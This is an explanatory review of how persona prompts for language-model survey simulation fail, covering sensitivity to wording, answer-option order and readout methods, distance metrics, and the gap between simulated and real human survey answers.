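# How persona prompts for language models fail: sensitivity to wording and mismatch with human answers

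## What persona prompts are and how their answers are checked

A persona prompt tells a large language model to answer as a described person or as a member of a group, such as a 45-year-old Hispanic woman or a named participant in a past survey. Social scientists, market researchers and product teams use the replies in place of answers from survey respondents or experimental subjects because they are cheaper to get. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) points out that a survey that takes months and thousands of dollars to field can be approximated in minutes for the price of a few calls to a model.

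Researchers have documented two separate ways persona prompts fail, and each needs its own test. Rewording the persona without changing whom it describes can change the model's answers. The answers can also differ, sometimes by a lot, from those of real people who fit the description.

### How the prompt works

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) give the example that "home" is likely after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but after "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely than "home".

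A persona prompt relies on the same mechanism with a longer text. The persona is placed before a fixed survey question and its answer options, and the model computes p(answer | persona, question). The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. The persona is context, just as "eat" is, and it changes the answer probabilities only as far as training has linked such descriptions to such answers. Wording might matter because "A Hispanic woman" and "Ms. Garcia" are different strings of tokens, and nothing in the mechanism guarantees the same probabilities after both.

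Researchers write personas in several grammatical forms, here called role formats. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 papers and found the direct form in 30, the third person in 14 and the interview in 4, with some papers using more than one. Adapted from their templates, one persona looks like this:

| Role format | Persona text | How the survey question follows |
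|---|---|---|
| Direct | "You are a Hispanic woman who lives in the U.S." | How would you answer the following question? |
| Third person | "Think of a Hispanic woman who lives in the U.S." | How would she answer the following question? |
| Interview | A transcript in which an interviewer has asked about gender, race and country, and the interviewee has replied "female", "Hispanic" and "I live in the U.S." | The interviewer asks the survey question next, and the model supplies the reply |

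The interview format suits a base model, which is trained only to continue text. "You are" is an instruction, so it is meant for an instruction-tuned model, which is trained further to follow instructions. The group label can vary too. Lutz and colleagues combined each of the three formats with three ways of conveying the demographics (a plain description, a form-like list of categories, and a surname with a title) and compared the nine resulting prompts.

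A persona prompt tells a model whom to play, while a user cue tells it whom it is talking to. User cues include "The user is a woman", "I am a woman", a female first name and a chat history written by a woman. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six such cues in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. In one example, Gemma 3 27B answered a health question "yes" without a cue and "no" once the user had stated a gender. Doctors had checked that the right answers to the medical questions did not depend on the user's demographics, so this change is a fault. A persona prompt, by contrast, is meant to change the answer. Many papers call both things "personas", but a finding about one does not carry over to the other without further evidence.

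### Why researchers expected it to work

The case for persona prompts rests largely on work by Argyle and colleagues with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. They argued that a language model contains many biases, one for each kind of person whose writing went into the training text, and that the right context can select among them. Critics had treated bias as a single slant that developers should remove. Argyle and colleagues defined algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those within human subgroups. They proposed four criteria for it, without numerical thresholds: readers should be unable to tell the generated text from human text; they should be able to infer the persona from the reply; the reply should follow naturally from the persona in form and content; and the relationships among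 attitudes, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data.

Silicon sampling was designed to correct for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters. It treats a model as implicitly holding a joint distribution of votes V and backgrounds B, which factors into P(V | B) and P(B). The model's P(B) is wrong for any real electorate, so the method takes backgrounds from a representative survey, the American National Election Studies (ANES), and uses the model only for P(V | B). The resulting silicon sample has one simulated respondent for each human one, so its mix of backgrounds matches the survey's, and its accuracy then depends on whether the model's conditional answers are right.

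GPT-3's predictions of how people voted were often close to survey results. Given up to ten facts about each respondent, it put the average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 at 0.391, compared with 0.404 in the survey. For Donald Trump, the figures were 0.432 and 0.477 in 2016, and 0.472 and 0.412 in 2020. In a second test, GPT-3 received a respondent's answers to eleven survey questions and predicted the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of questions differed from the human data by only 0.026 on average. In a third test, human judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the word lists written by people and 61.2% of those written by GPT-3.

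The breakdown by group gives some reason for caution. The ten facts included party identification and political ideology, and among strong partisans GPT-3 agreed with the respondent's actual vote 97% of the time in each election. Among pure independents it agreed 53% of the time in 2020, little better than a coin toss. So the method did best where the persona text nearly gave away the answer. Argyle and colleagues also said that they did not expect silicon answers to match particular individuals, but some later users have overlooked this limit. Their paper has still been very influential. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) counts more than 1,300 citations of it in about two years.

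Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, with less favorable results. They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, together with the answers of 60 demographic groups, and put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. With no persona, all 60 groups were closer to the overall American distribution of answers than any of the models was. They then used personas to steer the models toward 22 of the groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models moved modestly closer to the target group's answers, but the models that had matched some groups better than others still did.

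In that test, Santurkar and colleagues supplied the persona in three ways (as a previous survey answer, as a short biography and as an instruction to pretend) and, for each question, scored only the one that came closest to the human answers. A researcher without human answers cannot make that choice, so the modest gains in the study were obtained under favourable conditions. The scoring also leaves out any disagreement between the three wordings.

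### Taking an answer from the model

A researcher has to choose a method, or readout, for turning a model's output into a survey answer. There are three main kinds.

With a sampled reply, the model picks one option for each persona. The simulated share for an option is the number of personas that picked it divided by the total number that answered, just as in a human poll. With option probabilities, the researcher reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and so on as its next token, then rescales them to sum to one, as Santurkar and colleagues did. With a stated distribution, the researcher asks for the percentages and the model writes something like "A: 30%, B: 70%". When there are many personas, as in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), the researcher can average their stated distributions.

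Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* that the three methods do not agree. They started with a biased coin, telling models the probability of heads and asking for a flip. The probability the models assigned to the token for heads was far from the figure in the prompt. The models came much closer when they wrote out thirty flips in a row or stated the probability.

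The same thing happened with opinions. Meister and colleagues scored models by total variation distance from the human answers, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible score. GPT-4 scored 0.550 on its option probabilities, 0.278 when it wrote out thirty sample answers and 0.229 when it stated the distribution. Spreading the answers evenly over all options scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did much worse than an even spread on the first method and better on the other two. Part of the problem is overconfidence. Mathematically flattening GPT-4's option probabilities improved its score to 0.273, which suggests that they reflected fairly well which answers were popular but were far too concentrated on the top answer.

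The best way to read out a model's answers depends on the model. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated human behaviour, uses option probabilities for base models, and found stated distributions better for every instruction-tuned model it tested. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found most general-purpose models closer to humans when they stated a distribution than when they were sampled repeatedly. Models specialised for behavioural prediction tended to be closer when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated distributions.

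An accurate stated distribution may show that a model can describe a group, but it doesn't show that the model can act as a member of one. Researchers who want simulated people to argue, shop or fill in a long questionnaire need the second ability. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) notes that stated probabilities diverge from the choices models make, and calls the readout "a measurement decision" for that reason. Two studies that use the same model and personas can disagree because of the readout alone.

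### Measuring the distance from human answers

Suppose a survey item (a question with its answer options) asks whether people are very, somewhat or not at all worried about crime. Among the human respondents, 50% answer "very", 30% "somewhat" and 20% "not at all". These shares are the item's topline. Among the simulated respondents, the shares are 80%, 15% and 5%.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. Here the differences of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15 sum to 0.60, so the distance is 0.30. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, interpret it as the largest error in any share computed from the data. A researcher who used the simulation to estimate the share of people who are very worried, or less than very worried, would be wrong by 30 percentage points, the largest error for any grouping of the options.

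Total variation ignores the order of the options. In an example from Santurkar and colleagues, everybody in a population answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is nearly right, but it is as far from the humans as a model that always answers "not at all", at the maximum distance of 1. Santurkar and colleagues instead used the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps. In the crime example, 15% of answers move one step, from the second option to the first, and 15% move two steps, from the third to the first, so the distance is 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45.

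Some papers rescale this figure. Santurkar and colleagues divide it by the largest possible distance, here two steps, and subtract the result from 1, which gives an "alignment" of 0.775. That seems respectable even though the simulated share of unworried people is a quarter of the true share, so it helps to compare the score with that of an obviously bad model. A third common measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the average of how far each distribution diverges, in information terms, from the midpoint between them. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 when measured in bits, and here it is about 0.08.

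All of these measure distributional fidelity, which is how closely the spread of simulated answers matches the human spread. They don't measure individual fidelity, which is how well each simulated person's answers track those of the particular person described. A model can do better on one while doing worse on the other. For example, a model whose answers are unrelated to the individual will match a given respondent's answer 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) if it reproduces the human split of 50/30/20 exactly. With the distorted 80/15/5 split, it will match 45.5% of the time. If it always answers "very worried", it will match 50% of the time, even though its distribution is then the furthest of the three from the human one. Studies of digital twins, which are personas built from one real person's records, have to deal with this conflict directly.

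### Robustness and human match

Robustness to wording means that rewording a persona does not change the distribution of answers. Human match means that the answers resemble those of the people the persona describes. The crime item shows that a simulation can have either property without the other.

A model that gives 80/15/5 in the direct, third-person and interview formats is perfectly robust across them but still 0.30 away from the human answers. If another model gives 70/20/10 in one format and 30/40/30 in another, its pooled answers are 50/30/20, which matches the human answers exactly. But the two formats are 0.40 apart, and a researcher who had used only one would have been off by 0.20, in a direction that depended on the format. A good topline can also come from a single lucky wording, and a reader couldn't tell that from the topline alone.

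In practice, too, the method that best matches human answers is not always the most stable. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting an answer from ten models, across 32 million simulated responses. Asking the model to state a distribution over the options came closest to the human spread, but it did not give the most stable answers when the researchers relabelled the options or reversed their order. For the larger models, its agreement was 0.60, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.74 when the model had to choose a single option. This test varied the options rather than the wording of the persona, but the distinction between matching human answers and being stable applies to both.

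Ahnert and colleagues add that perfect agreement may not be desirable. Real people who share a few demographic traits still disagree, because those traits don't determine anyone's opinion. A model that gives one fixed answer for each persona will look very stable because it leaves out that disagreement. The fair test of robustness therefore compares the distributions of answers across wordings and allows single sampled replies to vary.

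Human match means little without a baseline. The most useful one is the no-persona control, which puts the same question to the same model without the persona text. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) applied this control to American data from the World Values Survey. The model Qwen3-4B matched 39.8% of respondents' answers with a persona of up to eight attributes and 39.1% without one, while random guessing would match 27.3%. Nearly all of the model's advantage over chance therefore came from reproducing answers common among Americans, and hardly any from the persona. Personas can add more than this. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study of European Social Survey items in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages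 from -0.03 to 0.52. Chen and colleagues use a stricter baseline, a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. A model has to beat this table to add anything to what the demographics already predict.

Human inconsistency sets the upper end of the scale. People asked the same question a few weeks apart often change their answers, and test-retest reliability measures how strongly the two sets agree. No simulation can be expected to predict people much better than their own earlier answers do, so many studies report results as a fraction of this reliability. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a marketing result in which models that replied in free text reproduced people's ranking of 57 personal-care products at about 90% of human test-retest reliability. Studies should report the reliability alongside the fraction, because the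 same 90% indicates weaker agreement when people's own answers are less stable.

The comparison works only with human retests, because a model set always to pick its most probable token will generally repeat itself word for word, whatever the quality of the answer. Consistency within a questionnaire can also mislead. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, warn that simulated answers are too consistent with one another, which makes the usual reliability statistics look better than the human data would justify.

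## Experiments that reword the persona

The most direct way to test robustness is to describe the same person in different words and compare the answers. But early work mostly compared answers with and without a persona. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, had 17 instruction-tuned models label texts from seven datasets for toxicity, hate speech, stance or sentiment. For example, they asked a model how a White, liberal woman aged 25 to 34 with a master's degree would rate the toxicity of a comment. For each text, they took the majority vote over several such personas and checked whether it differed from the label the same model gave without a persona.

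Beck and colleagues found that adding a persona to the prompt often changed the labels a model gave. The most extreme case was a small model called Dolly-V2, which changed more than 80% of its labels. But none of the changes was consistent across all 17 models, and the new labels were often no better. InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, matched individual annotators' toxicity labels 43% of the time without a persona and 44% of the time with the annotator's own profile. For sentiment, the figures were 34% and 37%. The largest gain in accuracy in the study was about eight percentage points. The results also varied widely with the wording of the prompt, so a large change in response to a persona is weak evidence that the new labels are right, or that they would stay the same if the prompt were reworded.

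### Free text: stereotypes, diversity and language

Lutz and colleagues wrote each of nine persona prompts in two phrasings, such as "You are" and "Act as", and gave them to five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups, which combined five racial or ethnic categories with three genders. They also answered 100 OpinionQA items as members of only eight of these groups, because that dataset has no data on Middle Eastern or nonbinary respondents.

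Lutz and colleagues measured stereotyping in the free text by counting "marked words", which appear significantly more often in one group's texts than in those of White or male personas. The most frequent included "resilience" for Black women, "heritage" for Asian women and "vibrant" for Hispanic women. They also measured diversity by converting each text into a numerical representation of its meaning and averaging the distances between texts written for the same group.

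Names and interviews worked best. Replacing a plain description ("a Hispanic woman") with a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia") removed 4 to 19 marked words, depending on the model, and replacing the direct format with an interview removed 3 to 15. Names also made the texts more diverse in all five models, and interviews did so in three. With the third-person format, the number of marked words rose slightly in one model, fell slightly in another and did not change significantly in the rest.

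The models also sometimes wrote in a language other than English, although every prompt was in English. This happened in up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas and at most 0.8% for the other racial and ethnic groups. These figures are averages, and the share depended heavily on a few words in the prompt. When OLMo-2-32B was told to "think of" a Hispanic person in a plain description, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were not in English. When the prompt gave the same facts in a form-like style ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic'"), the share was 2.3%, and with a surname it was zero.

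It is less clear that the surname prompts describe the same person. "Ms. Garcia" leaves the model to infer an ethnicity, and it may not infer the intended one. Lutz and colleagues used common surnames of Black Americans for some personas, and one model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. A drop in marked words could therefore mean that the model described a member of the group in a less stereotyped way, or that the surname indicated the group less strongly.

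The free text also has no human benchmark. Lutz and colleagues hold that self-descriptions should not differ by race or gender alone, and they score any such difference as a fault. That is a reasonable standard for avoiding stereotypes, but text with fewer marked words is not necessarily closer to what people in the group would write.

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B dropped the role more often in the interview format, either refusing to answer or describing themselves as an AI. For some combinations of prompt and group, Gemma did so every time. Lutz and colleagues removed these replies before scoring, so Gemma's gains from the interview format were measured only on the remaining replies.

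### Survey answers

The survey items have human answers to compare against, and wording had much smaller effects on them. The table shows how the prompt changed the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, as estimated by Lutz and colleagues' regressions for each model. Negative numbers are improvements. The last column gives the difference between Black and White personas for comparison.

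| Model | Interview instead of direct format | Surname instead of plain description | Black instead of White persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | -0.002 (not significant) | 0.000 (not significant) | -0.041 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | -0.019 | +0.005 | -0.035 |
| OLMo-2-32B | -0.013 | -0.010 | -0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | -0.009 | +0.003 (not significant) | -0.030 |
| Gemma-3-27B | -0.006 | +0.001 (not significant) | -0.040 |

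The interview format brought four of the five models closer to the human answers. Surnames brought one model closer and moved another slightly further away, so almost all the evidence for using names comes from the free text. In every model, the choice of group affected the distance from the human answers more than the choice of format or label did. Switching between the two phrasings had a significant effect in only two models, and that effect was smaller than the interview format's. Lutz and colleagues did not vary the order of the answer options, which can also change a model's answers.

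The smallest model, OLMo-2-7B, gave the best match, with an average distance of 0.13, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times its size, and Gemma-3-27B both did worse than random.

Much of this is probably due to the same overconfidence that Meister and colleagues found in GPT-4's option probabilities. Llama-3.3-70B was fairly good at picking the most popular option, but in 88% of cases it put more than 99.9% of the probability on one option, and human groups are hardly ever that unanimous. Overconfident option probabilities can't explain everything, because the 7B model also wrote more diverse self-descriptions with fewer marked words, which don't involve option probabilities. Five models from three families are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that a larger model will simulate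 people better.

### Details that should not matter

When rewording a persona changes a model's answer to an opinion question, it is hard to tell whether the change is a mistake. A name may hint at age, class or religion, and a person's opinions may depend on all three. Factual questions avoid this problem because the right answer is the same for everyone.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. They added irrelevant details to the prompt, such as "Your name is Fatima" or "Your favorite color is green", using twelve names and six colours. For each task they compared the worst-scoring name or colour with the no-persona control. The difference was significant in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage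 points. The 59% figure was for Llama-3.1-70B with colours. Model size had no significant effect on robustness across the three model families.

Taking the worst of twelve names exaggerates the problem somewhat, since one of the twelve would score below the control by chance. But a regression over all the names and colours also showed a significant average drop, which picking the worst name can't explain. Luz de Araujo and colleagues then told the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of their answers. This helped the two models with at least 70 billion parameters and tended to make the smaller ones worse.

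*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) had earlier found a milder effect. It compared ordinary personas with control personas, and accuracy under the controls stayed close to the no-persona score, so added text does not always disrupt a model. Both studies measured accuracy on tasks, and neither gives the size of the effect on a survey item. In surveys too, though, part of a persona's effect may have nothing to do with what the text tells the model about the person. Researchers who add names, hobbies and favourite foods to their personas are adding more text that could have this kind of effect.

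### When two wordings seem to agree

Researchers often check robustness by correlating the results from two wordings, but a high correlation is easy to misread. Weeber and colleagues show this most clearly, though they studied cues about the user rather than role-play. They gave seven models 1,666 questions on medical, legal, political and personal matters, using ten personas, each with one attribute, such as being Hispanic or being over 55. The cues were names, explicit statements and past conversations, each in two versions. They collected about 10.5 million responses.

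Across all the questions, personas and models, the results under any two cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. Results from different models correlated less strongly, at 0.68 to 0.88. On these figures, the choice of cue seems to matter little.

Which groups get different answers depends on how the model is given the user's gender, age or race. Weeber and colleagues tested for group differences in 24 combinations of a task with one of these attributes. They found a significant difference in 1 of the 24 when the user's name appeared in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), and in 20 when the user stated the attribute in a message. Past conversations with real people, the most natural of the cues, produced differences in 9 combinations, and another cue led to exactly the same differences in only 2 of those 9.

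A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that men get the answer "yes, see a doctor" 5% of the time on one question, 15% on the next, and so on up to 95% on the tenth. Under one cue, women get it three percentage points more often than men on every question, and under another, three points less often. The two cues lead to opposite conclusions about bias, yet the rank correlation between their results is about 0.98, because the rates differ far more between questions than between men and women.

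When past conversations signaled the user's race, scores were often lower for White users and higher for Black users. Stating the user's race explicitly reversed that order on two tasks, judging who was at fault in a personal dispute and writing about political issues. Some differences appeared with only one kind of cue. For example, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the user's age was stated explicitly.

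In the free text from the study by Lutz and colleagues, explicit labels similarly produced larger group differences than names did. This parallel is only suggestive, since a persona prompt that produced too few group differences would also be flawed.

### Whether a persona effect survives rewording

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether measurements of how strongly each attribute moves a model's answers still hold when the prompt is reworded. The study used 57 attributes, including gender, occupation, risk tolerance and sleep quality. Each question had two options, A and B.

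They worked with log odds, log p(A) − log p(B), which are zero when the two options are equally likely. A persona effect is the change in log odds when one attribute changes and the rest of the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model chooses the risky option A with 70% probability for a persona with high risk tolerance and 40% for one with low risk tolerance. The log odds are 0.85 and −0.41, so the persona effect is about 1.25.

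Instruction tuning did not change all persona effects by the same factor. The gain for an attribute such as risk tolerance is the number that, multiplied by the attribute's effect in the base model, best predicts its effect in the instruction-tuned version over many questions. A gain of 2 means that training doubled the effect. In OLMo-3, training amplified the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but it shrank the effect of gender in all three question types.

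To test rewording, Zhou and colleagues fitted a gain for each combination on two original prompt templates. The new template said "Profile of the respondent" instead of "Persona" and "Scenario" instead of "Situation", described the persona in the third person and asked for the respondent's choice. (This rewords the frame of the question as well as the persona.) They then predicted the instruction-tuned model's effects under the new wording in two ways:

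- **Reuse** keeps the old gains and multiplies all of them by one new number, in case the model has become more or less responsive overall.
- **Refitting** estimates every gain again from 181 questions asked in the new wording.

Both methods start from the base model's effects under the new wording and predict answers to 45 questions not used in the fitting. Refitting predicted better in all six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Its advantage ranged from 0.8 points in Qwen3 to 3.9 in OLMo-3, where a point is 1% of the total squared size of the effects to be predicted.

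Refitting predicted better than reuse because rewording changed some attributes' gains more than others. Reuse allows only one new number, so refitting would have helped little if rewording had scaled all the effects by the same factor. In three of the pairs, using the same gain for every attribute gave better predictions than keeping the old pattern.

However, some of the loss comes from the strictness of the rule. When Zhou and colleagues allowed two new numbers, one for the average gain and one for how far the attributes spread around it, reuse was no longer harmful, and refitting was significantly better in only three pairs. With eight questions per attribute, refitting did worse than simple reuse in every setting they tried, but it usually did better with 16 to 32.

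Most researchers have one instruction-tuned model and two versions of a prompt, so they have no use for a comparison with a base model. Zhou and colleagues also tested this case, using the effects of personas under the old wording to predict their effects under the new one. Their score is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the total squared size of the effects. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than assuming that personas have no effect.

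| Model | Old effects, unchanged | Old effects, one multiplier for all | Old effects, separate multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.685 | 0.715 | 0.749 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3 | 0.279 | 0.810 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.779 |
| Tülu-3 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.839 |

In Qwen3, rewording mostly changed the overall strength of the persona effects, and a single multiplier recovered nearly all the lost prediction accuracy. In OLMo-3, a single multiplier didn't help, but a separate multiplier for each attribute did. Even after refitting, between 16% and 25% of the squared size of the effects remained unpredicted, because rewording changed an attribute's effect differently on different questions, which a multiplier for the attribute can't capture. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and chose between two options, so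 the exact figures may not hold for larger models or free text.

When both the wording and the worked examples in the prompt changed, the old and new gains correlated at 0.15 to 0.63 once Zhou and colleagues had subtracted the average gain. Without that subtraction, the correlations were 0.97 to 0.99, which would again have made the results look much better.

An example adapted from their appendix shows why. Two attributes have gains of 1.1 and 0.9 under the old wording, and 0.9 and 1.1 under the new one. The gains have swapped, but their uncentred correlation is still 0.98 because all four numbers are close to 1. Subtracting the average of 1 leaves 0.1 and −0.1 under the old wording and −0.1 and 0.1 under the new one, a correlation of −1. Here, reusing the old gains gives about four times the squared error of using a single gain for both attributes. The high correlation showed only that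 the gains were mostly positive and of similar size.

Other changes to the prompt did less harm than new wording. When only the worked examples changed, the old pattern still did better than a single shared gain in four of the six pairs. In a separate test with 16 psychological, value and emotional attributes, the pattern also carried over between personas from five countries in all five models. Gains did not carry over well from one model to another. With one new multiplier, gains taken from another model did worse than a single shared gain in 40 of 42 transfers. A second multiplier removed the losses but produced no significant benefit.

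The largest change came from lengthening the description. Zhou and colleagues inserted a single trait into a full synthetic profile, or replaced one field of it. In base models, the trait then had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. This could be reasonable, since one trait may well matter less when much else is known about the person. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra text's meaning from that of its length. In one model, the effects were so small that rounding errors hid them until the researchers switched to a more precise number format. Still, a test of one-line personas is a poor guide to how the same attribute will work in a long profile.

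### Responsive models and human answers

These comparisons between wordings don't require human answers, so a model's answers can be stable across wordings and still differ from people's. An appealing but questionable alternative is to choose the model whose answers change most between personas, on the theory that it uses the persona more.

Zhou and colleagues checked this theory against OpinionQA's human data. From the base model and further-trained versions in each of eight families, they picked the model whose answers differed most between groups, and then the model that best matched human answers on a set of development questions. In six families, the first pick matched people less well than the second on new questions. The gap was largest in Qwen2.5, at 1.26 nats on questions broken down by age and sex. A nat is a unit of prediction loss, and a 50/50 guess between two options has a loss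 of 0.69, so the first Qwen2.5 pick did much worse than guessing.

Responsiveness may not be the cause of the extra error. The more responsive model had always been through further training, so the comparison can't separate responsiveness from the other effects of that training. Overconfidence explains most of the extra error. When the researchers flattened each model's probabilities by a single factor, fitted to human answers, the extra error fell to at most 0.005 nats in every family.

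Flattening can't correct a model that has the groups in the wrong order. If the model predicts that regular churchgoers are more likely than others to choose A, and they are actually less likely, it will still predict that after flattening. Zhou and colleagues picked out 141 group differences that were large in one half of the human respondents. In the other half, 95% of these differences went in the same direction. The instruction-tuned models got the direction right 57% to 70% of the time, where chance is 50%, and the base models did about as well.

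The persona text still helped slightly. In the four model families with a reported comparison, naming the respondent's group reduced the loss by 0.006 to 0.015 nats compared with a prompt that described only an adult living in the United States. Even with that gain and the overconfidence corrected, these models were still 0.08 to 0.10 nats short of a perfect match with the human answers.

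## Experiments that change the question, the model version or the analysis

A model's answers can change even when the persona prompts stay the same. Researchers have tested this by changing the order of the answer options, the wording and order of the questions, and the model and its settings, and by rerunning a study unchanged.

### The order and labels of the answer options

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to answer 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the U.S. Census Bureau runs every year. They used no personas and read the answers from the probabilities the models assigned to the letters "A", "B" and so on.

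Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the letters in alphabetical order and moved the answers among them. If there are k answers and every order is tried equally often, a model whose choice depends only on their content will pick "A" with an average probability of 1/k. The researchers call any departure from 1/k A-bias. All the models they tested had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer.

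The standard correction is to average a model's answers over all orders of the answer choices. After this adjustment, the base models' answers split almost evenly on every question. Census respondents also split almost evenly on whether they are male or female, but most answer "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months.

A calculation shows why averaging has this effect. Suppose a model's content preference makes "No" nine times as likely as "Yes", and its letter preference multiplies the odds of whichever answer is labelled "A" by 20.

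| What drives the answer | Probability of "No" as option A | Probability of "No" as option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter preference only | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Content preference only | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Both | 99% | 31% | 65% |

If only the letter affects the model's choice, averaging the two orders gives an even split. If the letter and the content both affect it, the average is 65% rather than the 90% the model would have given without the letters, and a stronger letter preference would pull the average closer to 50%. A nearly even average can therefore mean either that the model has no real preference between the answers or that its letter preference hid one.

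The adjusted answers of instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 matched the human data best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

These results also suggest another explanation for the OpinionQA scores. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were most aligned with lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans, and that people over 65 and widowed people were poorly represented. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the best-aligned groups gave the most evenly spread answers in their categories and the two poorly represented groups gave the least evenly spread, so a model that answered at random would produce much the same ranking.

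The study is less informative about how well persona prompts can work. A model without a persona has no sex or income to report, so it is unclear what it should have answered. The study also used the readout method that had worked worst for GPT-4 in tests by Meister and colleagues. But adding a persona doesn't remove order effects. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) gave persona prompts to Phi-3-mini, a small model, and reversed the answer scale. The average answer to an item moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

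### Order effects in newer models

In a larger test, again without personas, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine instruction-tuned models 62 questions from the World Values Survey (*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*). They altered each question or its options in ten ways and repeated every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

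All nine models chose the option that was originally first more often when it was moved to last place. The increase ranged from 5% in one model to roughly twentyfold in another. Reversing the options left the distribution of answers unchanged on 69% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama-3.3-70B and none for Llama-3.2-1B. Model size explains only part of this difference, since the figure for Mistral-7B was 68%. Even the largest models changed their answers when the question was paraphrased.

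A preference for the last option and a preference for "A" do not necessarily conflict, because the two experiments changed different things. Rupprecht and colleagues moved each option together with its number, so they changed its position but not its label. In a review of this literature, *GYROval* (2026) concludes that the size of option bias is well established but its direction is still in dispute. Removing the letters reduces the bias but also makes models less accurate on knowledge tests. According to the review, permuting the options is the only workable remedy for hosted models that return only text.

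Tests from 2026 suggest that many current models have only small order effects, though these tests did not use persona surveys:

- In *PerSo* (2026), a benchmark about persuasion, 12 of 15 models chose the first of two options between 45% and 58% of the time. The other three preferred the second option.
- In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Anthropic's Claude placed 22.1% of 29,580 answers about escalation on the first of five positions, where 20% would be expected by chance.
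- *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small effects, but GPT-5 mini favoured the last-listed option by 23 percentage points when it answered yes or no, and the first-listed option by 16 points when it restated its view freely.

Small open models still show order effects on opinion questions. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found systematic order effects on four-option OpinionQA items in every model it tested. Researchers therefore can't assume that a new model is free of them, and the GPT-5 mini results show that they have to test for order effects with the same readout they use in their study.

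### The wording and order of the questions

In the clearest recent test with fixed personas, Kim and Cho (2026, *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*) asked simulated South Koreans whether they used various digital services. One item described short-form video as an "OTT" service, a term for streaming over the internet. They removed that term, named the places where people watch such videos, and put both versions to the same 1,144 personas.

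Changing the question's wording raised the share of Gemini 3.5 Flash's personas who said they watched short-form video from 31.6% to 76.8%. For EXAONE, a model developed in Korea, the share rose from 52.9% to 81.3%. The share in the real survey, which used the original wording, was about 70%, so both models went from well below the human result to above it.

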